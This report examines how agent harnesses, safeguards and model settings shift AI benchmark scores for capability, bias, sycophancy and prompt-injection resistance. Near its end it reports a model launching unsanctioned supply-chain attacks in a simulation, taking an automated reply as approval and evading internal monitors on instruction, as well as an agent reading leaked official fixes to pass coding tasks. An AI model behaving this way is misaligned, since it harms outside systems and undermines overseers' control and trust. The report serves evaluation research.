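The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores in its best and worst harnesses. A software fault on Anthropic's side broke many Claude runs, mostly in the two planning harnesses. The last column counts those runs as failures, and the other two columns leave them out.

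| Model | Level 1, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 showed the largest difference at Level 2, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller than 28 points. The fault occurred when Claude tried to fetch web pages, so leaving out those runs may have removed some of the harder questions from the planning harnesses' results. Counting all those runs as failures reduces the difference to 14 points, which understates the effect. The smallest gaps in the table could be due to chance, because each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst and so can never be negative.

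The 28-point difference also reflects different tools. ReAct had a full web browser where the other two harnesses had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Only the two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the harness organises the work. A harness that helps one model can lower another's score. Haiku scored 22.6% at Level 1 with planner-then-executor, clearly below its score with planner-actor-rater. Gemini did better with planner-then-executor at Level 2, at 86.0% compared with 75.2%, though that difference is less certain.

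Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the harness. Within the Claude family, this was true for the easier tasks, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but not for the harder ones. One family on one benchmark can't establish a general rule, and the models ran without extended reasoning, which many people would turn on. The result still counts against the hope that better models will make the choice of harness unimportant.

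Two differences between the runs may partly explain why planning helped. At Level 2, ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 and 6 for the planning harnesses. In attempts with a tool error, ReAct reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. A reviewer may catch mistakes, or a written plan may remain usable after a failed step, but Starace did not test either explanation.

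### Whether rankings survive a change of harness

Large harness effects are not new. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the 29-point gap is close to the largest Starace found.

According to Starace, a 2026 study by Ndzomga found that changing the harness made absolute scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable. The study covered eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. The result is close to what we would see if every model gained equally from a better harness, and it suggests that rankings can still separate strong models from weak ones.

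Changing the harness or tools can reverse the order of the best models, whose scores are often only a few points apart. In Starace's Level 2 results, Gemini led GPT-5.5 by 86.0% to 82.2% with planner-then-executor, but trailed it by 75.2% to about 78% with planner-actor-rater. In OpenAI's table of results for Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro is three points ahead of GPT-5.5 without tools and 0.8 points behind it with tools. Chance could explain some of these differences, but companies advertise leads of this size.

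### A shared harness or a tuned one

ARC Prize uses a shared harness because it wants to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human ingenuity that goes into a system built for one task. In an early experiment with Duke University, The Decoder reports, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness had supplied a strategy for the familiar game that didn't transfer to the other.

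That experiment is weaker evidence against the Provider Adapter, because the adapter's memory handling is general-purpose and contains no strategy for the games. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it tests them under unfamiliar conditions. But nobody outside OpenAI can read the hidden reasoning that its preferred settings preserve.

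A simple equation shows what a comparison between tuned systems mixes together. Suppose model A runs in its own harness a, model B runs in its own harness b, and h is a harness they share. Then

s(A, a) − s(B, b) = [s(A, h) − s(B, h)] + [gain of A from a − gain of B from b]

The first bracket is the difference under equal conditions, and the second is the difference in what tuning added. You can't separate them from the two tuned scores alone. In OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol, the 92.1-point gap is 54.9 points in the shared harness plus 37.2 from changing Astra's harness. Sol's gain from tuning counts as zero here because it stayed in the plain harness. But Sol had gained 25 points on the public games from retained reasoning and compaction, so the gap would probably have been well below 92 points if both models had been given those features.

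OpenAI's playbook for outside testers recommends using the same setup for every model when ranking them, and the best realistic setup when estimating what a model can do. OpenAI used a generic harness to make what it called a fair comparison of Astra with rival models on computer-use safety. Capability estimates are harder to get right, because tuning takes work and testers rarely tune equally for every model, so a model can look weaker partly because testers spent less time on it. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models in its time-horizon study and did less for the others.

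Starace suggests running at least one alternative harness to see whether a score is fragile. This takes little effort compared with tuning a harness for every model, and it would have shown the large gap for Opus 4.7. Similar scores on two harnesses can't prove that a score is stable, since a third harness might still change it.

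## Whether safety scores hold when the model runs inside a harness

Harnesses can change capability scores by tens of percentage points, and they may also affect how safely a model behaves. Most published safety scores don't measure this effect, because testers send a question straight to the model and score the reply, while many products run the same model inside a harness.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six models with and without a harness. The version of 1 October 2026 covers 60,112 scored answers. Its figures differ from those in earlier versions, one of which used a less reliable method to detect refusals.

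### Six models, four benchmarks and three harnesses

The models, in their versions of February 2026, were DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks:

- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias. A passage describes people from different groups, and the model must say which of them fits a description. In half the design the passage doesn't say, so the safe answer is "unknown".
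- TruthfulQA (817) asks questions that invite common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy benchmark (500) tests whether a model tells users what they want to hear. A user reveals an opinion, and the model passes if it chooses an answer that resists the pressure to agree.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined (500), test refusals. The model should answer 375 harmless requests and refuse 125 harmful ones.

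The first three are multiple-choice, so a program could read off the chosen letter. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the replies to the refusal benchmark. To blind the judging, software first removed signs of which model and harness had produced each reply.

Each model answered the questions in four ways:

- With direct access, the model received the question in a single call.
- In ReAct, it could reason and use tools for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question itself.
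- In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer for bias, flattery, errors and harm, and the first copy could revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the same model (the workers) answered them, and a final call (the reducer) combined the results.

Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. He lists his departures from the plan, which include adding Mistral, changing the statistical model, and replacing the sycophancy questions after realising that the original ones tested factual knowledge about AI. He also discarded 2,696 answers, 2,000 of them because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered the sycophancy questions in place of Gemini 3 Pro. The study therefore has no sycophancy results for Gemini.

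### The average effects

Across all models and questions, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct access, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent harness and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more failure for every 14 questions. ReAct and the multi-agent harness each lowered it by 0.8 points. Both met the test for equivalence to direct access that Gringras had set in advance, which required the 90% interval for a harness's effect to lie entirely within 2 points of zero.

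The averages depend on the mix of benchmarks, each of which defines a safe answer differently. The next table shows the change from direct access on each benchmark, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

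If each benchmark counted equally, the map-reduce loss would be about 5.2 points instead of 7.3. The multi-agent harness looks harmless on average mostly because its loss on BBQ and its gain on TruthfulQA nearly cancel.

The multi-agent loss on BBQ seems to come from too much caution rather than more prejudice. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer and rose slightly when it didn't. In a separate experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the review instructions. Strict instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. On passages that gave the answer, the models chose "unknown" more than three times as often.

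The map-reduce gain on the refusal benchmark isn't clearly an improvement in safety either. Three quarters of the requests are harmless, so a model that complied with everything would score 75%, slightly above the 74.5% average for direct access. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused 83.2% of harmful ones, down from 94.4%.

The small average effect of ReAct is weak evidence about agents that rely on tools. The harness called the model again only after a tool call, and about three quarters of the ReAct runs had no tool calls. In those runs, ReAct differed from direct access only in its added instructions.

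### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Map-reduce did most of its damage on multiple-choice questions, and Gringras traced what each call received:

1. The harness gives the model the full question, with its answer options, and asks for a list of sub-questions.
2. The model writes the sub-questions, usually three, and nearly always leaves out the options.
3. Each worker receives only its own sub-question and answers in free text.
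4. The reducer receives those answers along with the original question and options, and must choose one of the options.

In 150 traced runs, option markers such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of the inputs to the first step but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. Some of the original questions had no options.

An invented question in the style of BBQ shows how this could change an answer. In the passage, an older and a younger colleague both try a new program, and the question is which of them struggled. The options are the older colleague, the younger colleague and "not enough information". A worker that receives only "What difficulties do older people have with new software?" will probably list some. The reducer then has to choose an answer with that list in its input, which makes the biased option look better supported than it is.

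Gringras tested the explanation by giving the options back to every worker, with a note to consider them. Five models answered 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
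| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, these models recovered about 60% of the loss. Missing options therefore probably explain much of the loss for some models, but not for Llama 4. The estimate is rough because the note to workers was itself a change, and Gringras ran this version separately from the others.

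Longer reasoning doesn't explain the loss. When Gringras asked models to reason step by step without splitting the question, scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, on questions where map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points. He also used LangChain, a framework for building agents, to run a map-reduce chain whose workers could see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, this chain lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 4 points, while his own version lowered it by 28.

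### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of one question

Gringras then tested how much the answer format matters by itself. He gave five models 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Each model answered directly and through a harness that showed every worker the full question. The harness made little difference overall, and the table combines the direct and harness results. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and the AI facts are the questions he had first mistaken for a sycophancy test.

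| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI facts | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the safety benchmarks, the same models scored about 5 to 20 points safer when they wrote their own answers than when they picked from multiple-choice options. Training can't explain the difference, because the models were identical in both tests. The difference may come partly from the scoring, since a program checked the multiple-choice letters while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended answers. The models may also have behaved differently, because a multiple-choice question shows them the flattering answer they would otherwise have to write themselves.

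Gringras attributes the gap to measurement, because his design can't separate scoring from behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 audited 30 open-ended BBQ answers and found none that the judge had passed too easily. That is weak reassurance, and no human has rescored the open-ended answers blind.

The format can also change which model scores best. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in multiple-choice form (57.1% to 42.1%) but lower in open-ended form (60.0% to 75.0%). The open-ended result is probably the better guide for a chatbot, while the multiple-choice result may suit a system that sorts cases into fixed categories.

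These results seem to conflict with the map-reduce findings, since removing the answer options raised BBQ scores in the format test, but hiding them from workers lowered BBQ scores in the main study. With map-reduce, DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on ambiguous questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. The results probably differ because the open-ended test accepted a free answer as final, while map-reduce converted several partial answers back into one of the original options. If so, the 7.3-point loss may not apply to a product that splits up open questions and returns open answers.

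Other work finds that answer format has large effects. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B was the most biased of three small models with fixed options and the least biased with open answers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds that models refuse questions about hazardous knowledge less often when they have to answer with a letter. A multiple-choice score on such questions may therefore show what a model knows, but it is a poor guide to whether the model would tell a user.

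### Opposite effects on different models

The average effect of map-reduce on sycophancy was close to zero, but the effect varied widely between models. The table shows the share of answers that resisted the pressure to agree.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
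| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 are 38 points apart with direct access and 2.4 points apart with map-reduce. Anyone who chose Opus 4.6 for its independence would lose most of that advantage by running it in this harness.

Gringras suggests that the models differ in how much they pass on about the user. When the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6% of final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they didn't. Opus 4.6 passed on such details in about half its cases and Llama 4 in about a quarter. But DeepSeek passed them on most often and yet lost only 4.2 points, so this can be only part of the explanation. Gringras did not plan this analysis in advance, and it shows only a correlation.

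Across all four benchmarks, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 15.5 points and DeepSeek's by 15.1, while Llama 4's rose by 0.9. Llama 4 moved from last place to second among the five models with complete data.

Gringras also calculates that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of harness 0.5%. This comparison understates the importance of harnesses because the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, from 33.8% safe answers on sycophancy to 90.8% on BBQ, and because opposite effects on different models cancel out in the harness figure. He recommends testing each configuration and proposes a scorecard that lists them separately, partly because his estimate of a combined score's reliability is extremely uncertain.

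### Answers that the scoring program can't read

Sometimes a model gives no recognisable choice, so the program can't score its answer. Gringras's main analysis counts such answers as unsafe. If u is the share of unreadable answers and r is the safe share of the readable ones, then

measured safety = (1 − u) × r

A harness that makes answers harder to read therefore lowers measured safety even if r stays the same. Gringras also calculated the effects excluding unreadable answers. The table gives three contrasting cases from the multiple-choice benchmarks.

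| Model and harness | Unreadable, direct | Unreadable, harness | Effect if counted as unsafe | Effect if left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, ReAct | 1.0% | 3.4% | −1.6 points | +0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, map-reduce | 0.3% | 5.7% | −14.7 points | −10.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2, map-reduce | 3.2% | 1.1% | −23.1 points | −25.0 points |

For Gemini, ReAct can appear harmful or helpful depending on whether unreadable answers are counted or left out. For Opus 4.6, about a quarter of the apparent loss with ReAct comes from unreadable answers. DeepSeek's loss grows when these answers are left out, because it gave more of them with direct access than with ReAct.

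Counting unreadable answers as unsafe makes sense for a product that can't proceed without a valid choice, but less sense when measuring bias or sycophancy, since a garbled answer shows neither. Leaving them out can also mislead, because the questions that produce them may be harder than the rest. The simplest solution is to report the score with and without them, which requires no extra runs.

The cause may also lie outside the model. When Gemini ran through the hosting service OpenRouter, 3.0% of its multiple-choice answers were unreadable, compared with 0.6% through each of Google's own two services. A configuration error had limited every reply to 1,024 tokens, half the limit Gringras had planned for the harnesses, and some of Gemini's longer ReAct replies were probably cut off.

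The rule the program uses to pick out the answer in a reply can matter even more. Llama 4 often writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. Taking the last marked answer instead of the first raised its BBQ accuracy in one condition from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side test of commercial frameworks, a faulty rule read the word "I" as an answer letter, which made a 15-point difference between two frameworks look like 48 points. Gringras found the fault by reading the replies, and says that checking alternative statistical analyses had not revealed it.

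### Limits of the study

Gringras, the sole author, built the testing software largely with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Small choices about prompts or answer formats could favour that model. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. Without Opus 4.6, the average map-reduce loss is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of the other two harnesses are no longer statistically significant. The main finding doesn't depend on Opus 4.6, but an independent team should repeat the study with software built another way.

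The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals. Gringras did not test whether a harness changes help with weapons, cyberattacks or deliberate deception, so the 7.3-point figure can't be used to correct scores on tests of catastrophic risk. He argues that those scores may also depend on format, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

The harnesses were also simpler than many products, since none searched the web or kept a long-term memory. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) studied web search in eight small open models. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, the models averaged 2.66 as searching agents and 2.47 when they answered inline, outside the agent setup. The difference is small, and three of the eight models scored slightly lower as agents.

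### Studies of agents with tools

Several other studies in 2026 gave agents tools and tasks in simulated workplaces. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) planted prompt injections in otherwise ordinary tasks. They tested four models in three harnesses, running each of 128 cases three times. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
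|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was about as vulnerable as DeepSeek in OpenClaw, but only about a third as vulnerable in the other two harnesses. The average over the four models ranged from 33% in Nanobot to 55% in OpenClaw, so here the harness also affected the average.

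An agent can also look safer because it does less. DeepSeek completed 80.0% of its legitimate tasks in Nanobot and 94.5% in OpenClaw, which may account for part of its lower attack rate in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 completed over 92% in all three harnesses, so inactivity can't explain its results.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern that Gringras saw for sycophancy. The average score across eight models was almost the same in each of three harnesses (51.8, 50.4 and 52.3), but individual models' scores shifted by up to 15 points, and not all in the same direction.

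*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found more stable results than HarnessRisk. Its coding agents had harm rates of 70.5%, 67.8% and 68.0% in three harnesses, and the models ranked in largely the same order in each. The results may differ because SABER mostly tests what a model does with a command line, which coding harnesses generally provide, while HarnessRisk focuses on things that harnesses handle differently, such as permissions, memory and extensions. Safety rankings may therefore hold across similar harnesses, but there is little reason to rely on this when the harness controls what the agent may do.

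The instructions in a harness can affect safety scores, as can its structure. *ClawsBench* (2026) reports that adding skills (written guides to using particular tools) raised the rate of unsafe actions, and that adding a general prompt counteracted the increase. Without either, 39% to 65% of runs ended within three steps. An agent tested this way could look safe only because it hadn't worked out how to use its tools.

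Agents also make it harder to decide what to score. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that attempt a forbidden tool call and then refuse the request in their final text. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that a model's refusal rate in text was a poor guide to how safely it used tools. Stronger safety instructions reduced the mismatch between text and tool use from 37% to 11% for a Llama model, but a Qwen model remained at 39%.

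Warnings are no more reliable than refusals as a sign that a run was safe. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 54.7%. The model therefore identified a risk and the attack still succeeded in at least 46.9% of runs. A test that scored only what the model wrote would have counted many of those runs as safe.

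## How safeguards and model settings change measured risk

Whoever builds an agent chooses its harness, but the company that serves the model usually chooses the safeguards and may vary them by customer. Settings such as reasoning effort can also change how the same model behaves.

### Three versions under one name

The *bare model* is the model with its safeguards off, except for its trained refusals. The public product has further protections, and OpenAI adds classifiers and offline threat detection to guard against cyber abuse. Some companies also offer approved customers a less restricted version. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of Astra helps with defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocks exploit creation, while trusted users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme will eventually be able to do more.

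| Version | Protections in place | Whom its figures describe |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Trained refusals only | Someone with stolen or openly released weights, an attacker who has got past the safeguards, or a developer running unprotected tests |
| Public product | Trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring | A member of the public with an account |
| Version for approved users | Trained refusals and fewer blocks | An approved customer, or a criminal using that customer's account |

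Someone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and can also retrain it. Retraining can weaken refusals, so even the figure for the bare model may be too low. In October 2026, AISI reported that leaving dangerous data out of training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models but would not necessarily survive further training, though language models may behave differently. AISI's Zero Energy results, measured on bare models, give some idea of what a thief could do. Help Net Security reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and a median solve of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A thief would also have to find suitable hardware.

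The victim of a prompt injection attack is the person running the model, who therefore wants the safeguards on. Meta releases model weights and a separate set of filters, LlamaFirewall. VentureBeat reports that these filters cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks. The lower figure is useful to a business that installs the filters, but a criminal who downloads the weights to do harm has no reason to install them.

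Switching safeguards off for a test can itself create risk. In one exercise of 122 runs, AISI disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and gave agents open internet access, to match what a capable human attacker could do. This exposed anyone the agents could reach outside the test to models running without those classifiers. OpenAI says that in AISI's testing under these conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a simulated network.

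### The Astra simulation

After several incidents in which agents attacked real systems during cyber evaluations, AISI tested whether Astra would do the same (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulated the whole scenario, so no action touched a real system. It asked Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation, and switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

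Help Net Security reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. If Astra and Sol had equal numbers of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The 95% Wilson intervals would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. The uncertainty would be greater if many runs shared a scenario.

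AISI's instructions and replies may have affected the rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. AISI also rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't fully explain the attacks.

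The test shows that the bare pre-release model would sometimes attack out-of-scope systems unprompted, and did so more often than its predecessors in these scenarios. It doesn't show how often the released product would. In a simple case where a block ends the attempt, the product's rate would be

rate of completed attacks = rate with safeguards off × share of attacks the safeguards miss

If the safeguards missed 5% of attacks, the rate in AISI's scenarios would be about 1.5%, and if they missed half, it would be 14.6%. A test with the classifiers off can't show which figure is closer. AISI notes that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's external tool use for misalignment, but found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to. A monitor may therefore miss more with one model than with another.

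The rate with safeguards off would probably also differ in ordinary use, since most customers don't ask for cyber evaluations. An approved security tester who gives Astra difficult offensive tasks would be much closer to AISI's scenario. The simulation could have raised or lowered the rate, because signs of a test may lead a model to behave better, as if under scrutiny, or worse, as if nobody would be hurt. From the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

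### A browser agent with and without safeguards

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports results for the same model with safeguards on and off. According to VentureBeat, professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, made ten attempts to hijack the model in each of 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. The table compares their results with those of Shade, an automated attacker, against a coding agent. Both sets of figures are for attempts with thinking on.

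| Opus 4.8 agent | Success per attempt, safeguards off | Success per attempt, safeguards on | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |

Without safeguards, the browser agent's rate was more than four times the coding agent's. With safeguards, it was about a quarter of the coding agent's. The attackers differed, so this isn't a strict comparison between browsers and coding. But someone who used only the rates without safeguards to decide which product needed more attention could easily choose the wrong one.

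The 0.5% figure applies to Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Cowork. According to VentureBeat, developers who build software on the model through Anthropic's API don't get those safeguards. A company building its own browser agent should therefore start from the 31.5% figure and test how much its own protections reduce it.

### Comparing a bare model with a rival's product

A developer can switch off the safeguards on its own model but usually not on a rival's. Its published comparison may then set its own bare model beside other companies' protected public services. Let A be the bare model, B the rival, and s the attack success rate:

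s(A, off) − s(B, on) = [s(A, off) − s(B, off)] + [s(B, off) − s(B, on)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models, and the second is the effect of B's safeguards. Safeguards normally lower the success rate, so this comparison makes A look worse than it is. For example, Opus 4.8's success rate in the browser is about 60 times as high without safeguards as with them.

Comparing a model without safeguards to a service that has them can only make the model look worse, so if the model still does better, its advantage is probably real. For example, Opus 5 without safeguards did better than Sol's public service on Gray Swan's benchmark (2.0% against 20.0% within 15 attempts, where lower is better), and its safeguards would most likely have widened the gap.

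When the bare model does worse, the comparison is weak evidence of which model is more resistant. VentureBeat warns against comparing Opus 4.8's 31.5% with OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which means that 3.7% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI tested connectors, which link the model to outside services, against attacks it already knew, while Anthropic's attackers adapted to the model's responses.

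Figures may not be comparable even when the attacks come from the same source. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports a 27.0% attack success rate for Sol across 15 attempts, using 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competition. Anthropic's card reported 20.0% for Sol. The selection of attacks, the version of Sol or its protections may have differed. The Astra card also reports 8.5% for Astra with safeguards enabled, but its jailbreak tests leave out the production safeguards. Readers therefore need to check the configuration for each result, even within one document.

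### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. In an agent, it can also change how much the model plans and how many tools it calls, although the weights stay the same.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. According to its results section, accuracy was equal or lower with higher effort in 21 of them. Some of the 21 may be ties, but people often cite the paper as finding 21 declines, and its abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. Even if all 21 were declines, 21 or more would occur about one time in five if effort made no difference and the combinations were independent.

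The experiment covered Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, all now old models. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, and the baseline was no reasoning. The finding is reasonable evidence that extra reasoning didn't reliably help those agents, but it doesn't show that more effort generally harms accuracy.

The more recent *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares effort levels across eight models and four benchmarks, keeping the tasks, prompts and harness fixed. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high effort, gaining five tasks and losing eight. Each agent task was run only once per effort level, and a split of eight to five is well within chance. In a separate check with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict.

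Reasoning effort has a clearer effect on cost. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sol solved at every effort level, extra high effort cost about 2.5 times as much as low. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money, because some agents then took many more steps. Sun and colleagues found that starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a verified failure matched or beat constant maximum effort. A product that works this way doesn't have a single effort level to match with a published score.

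Other experiments show why no fixed correction for effort would work:

- In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher effort raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of completed episodes from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder condition.
- In *CLASHarness* (2026), going from low to high effort improved five of ten models and left four unchanged. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because repetitive reasoning used up its 20 allowed steps.
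- In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Opus 5 scored the same at all five effort levels on two software tasks, but it already had full sub-scores at the default level and so had no room to improve.
- *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) analysed 140 runs and found that the effect on quality depended on the metric. The clearest effect was on resource use.

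A higher effort setting can also increase unwanted behaviour. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment can expose the official fix in a project's history. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort therefore probably came from reading the official fixes.

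This controlled measurement covers shortcut-taking and doesn't show whether effort changes refusals of harmful requests. The Opus 4.8 browser test is weak evidence about security. With safeguards on, 0.5% of attempts succeeded with thinking and none succeeded without it. But 0.5% of 1,290 attempts is only about six successes, which may have come from very few environments. Without thinking, zero successful environments out of 129 is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%, by the 3/n rule.

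### Sampling temperature

A language model gives each possible next token a score, z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. At temperature T, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature setting (T) controls how evenly probability is spread across tokens, with lower values favoring the highest-scoring token. In an invented example, the first token decides whether the model refuses or complies with a harmful request, and the model complies 1% of the time at T = 1. That rate falls to about 0.01% at T = 0.5 and rises to about 4.5% at T = 1.5. Over 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 2% at T = 0.5 and 87% at T = 1.

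Raising the temperature has the opposite effect on a request that the model usually answers. If the chance of compliance is 90% at T = 1, it falls to about 81% at T = 1.5. These opposite shifts can cancel in an average, as they largely did in the experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues with two Llama 2 models.

That experiment is still useful because it varied the settings directly, but it tested old, small models, so its numbers shouldn't be applied to current products. Comparisons of other settings can also hide the effect of temperature. Sun and colleagues left sampling at each provider's or harness's defaults, so a user who changes them may get different results.

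### System prompts

A system prompt can specify what is in scope, when the model should ask for approval and what kind of answer it should give. Unlike a technical block, these instructions work only if the model follows them.

OpenAI tested agents in realistic workplace software, using tasks that included ambiguous instructions and complex permissions to create chances for mistakes. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a part of the agent's instructions that sets when it must pause for the user's approval. OpenAI's users get this policy by default.

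| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half and Astra's by about an eighth. Astra's rate was 15.4 percentage points lower than Sol's without the policy and 5.0 points lower with it, so the comparison without the policy overstates how much safer a customer would be after switching from Sol to Astra. A business that replaces the default instructions with its own may see rates closer to those measured without the policy.

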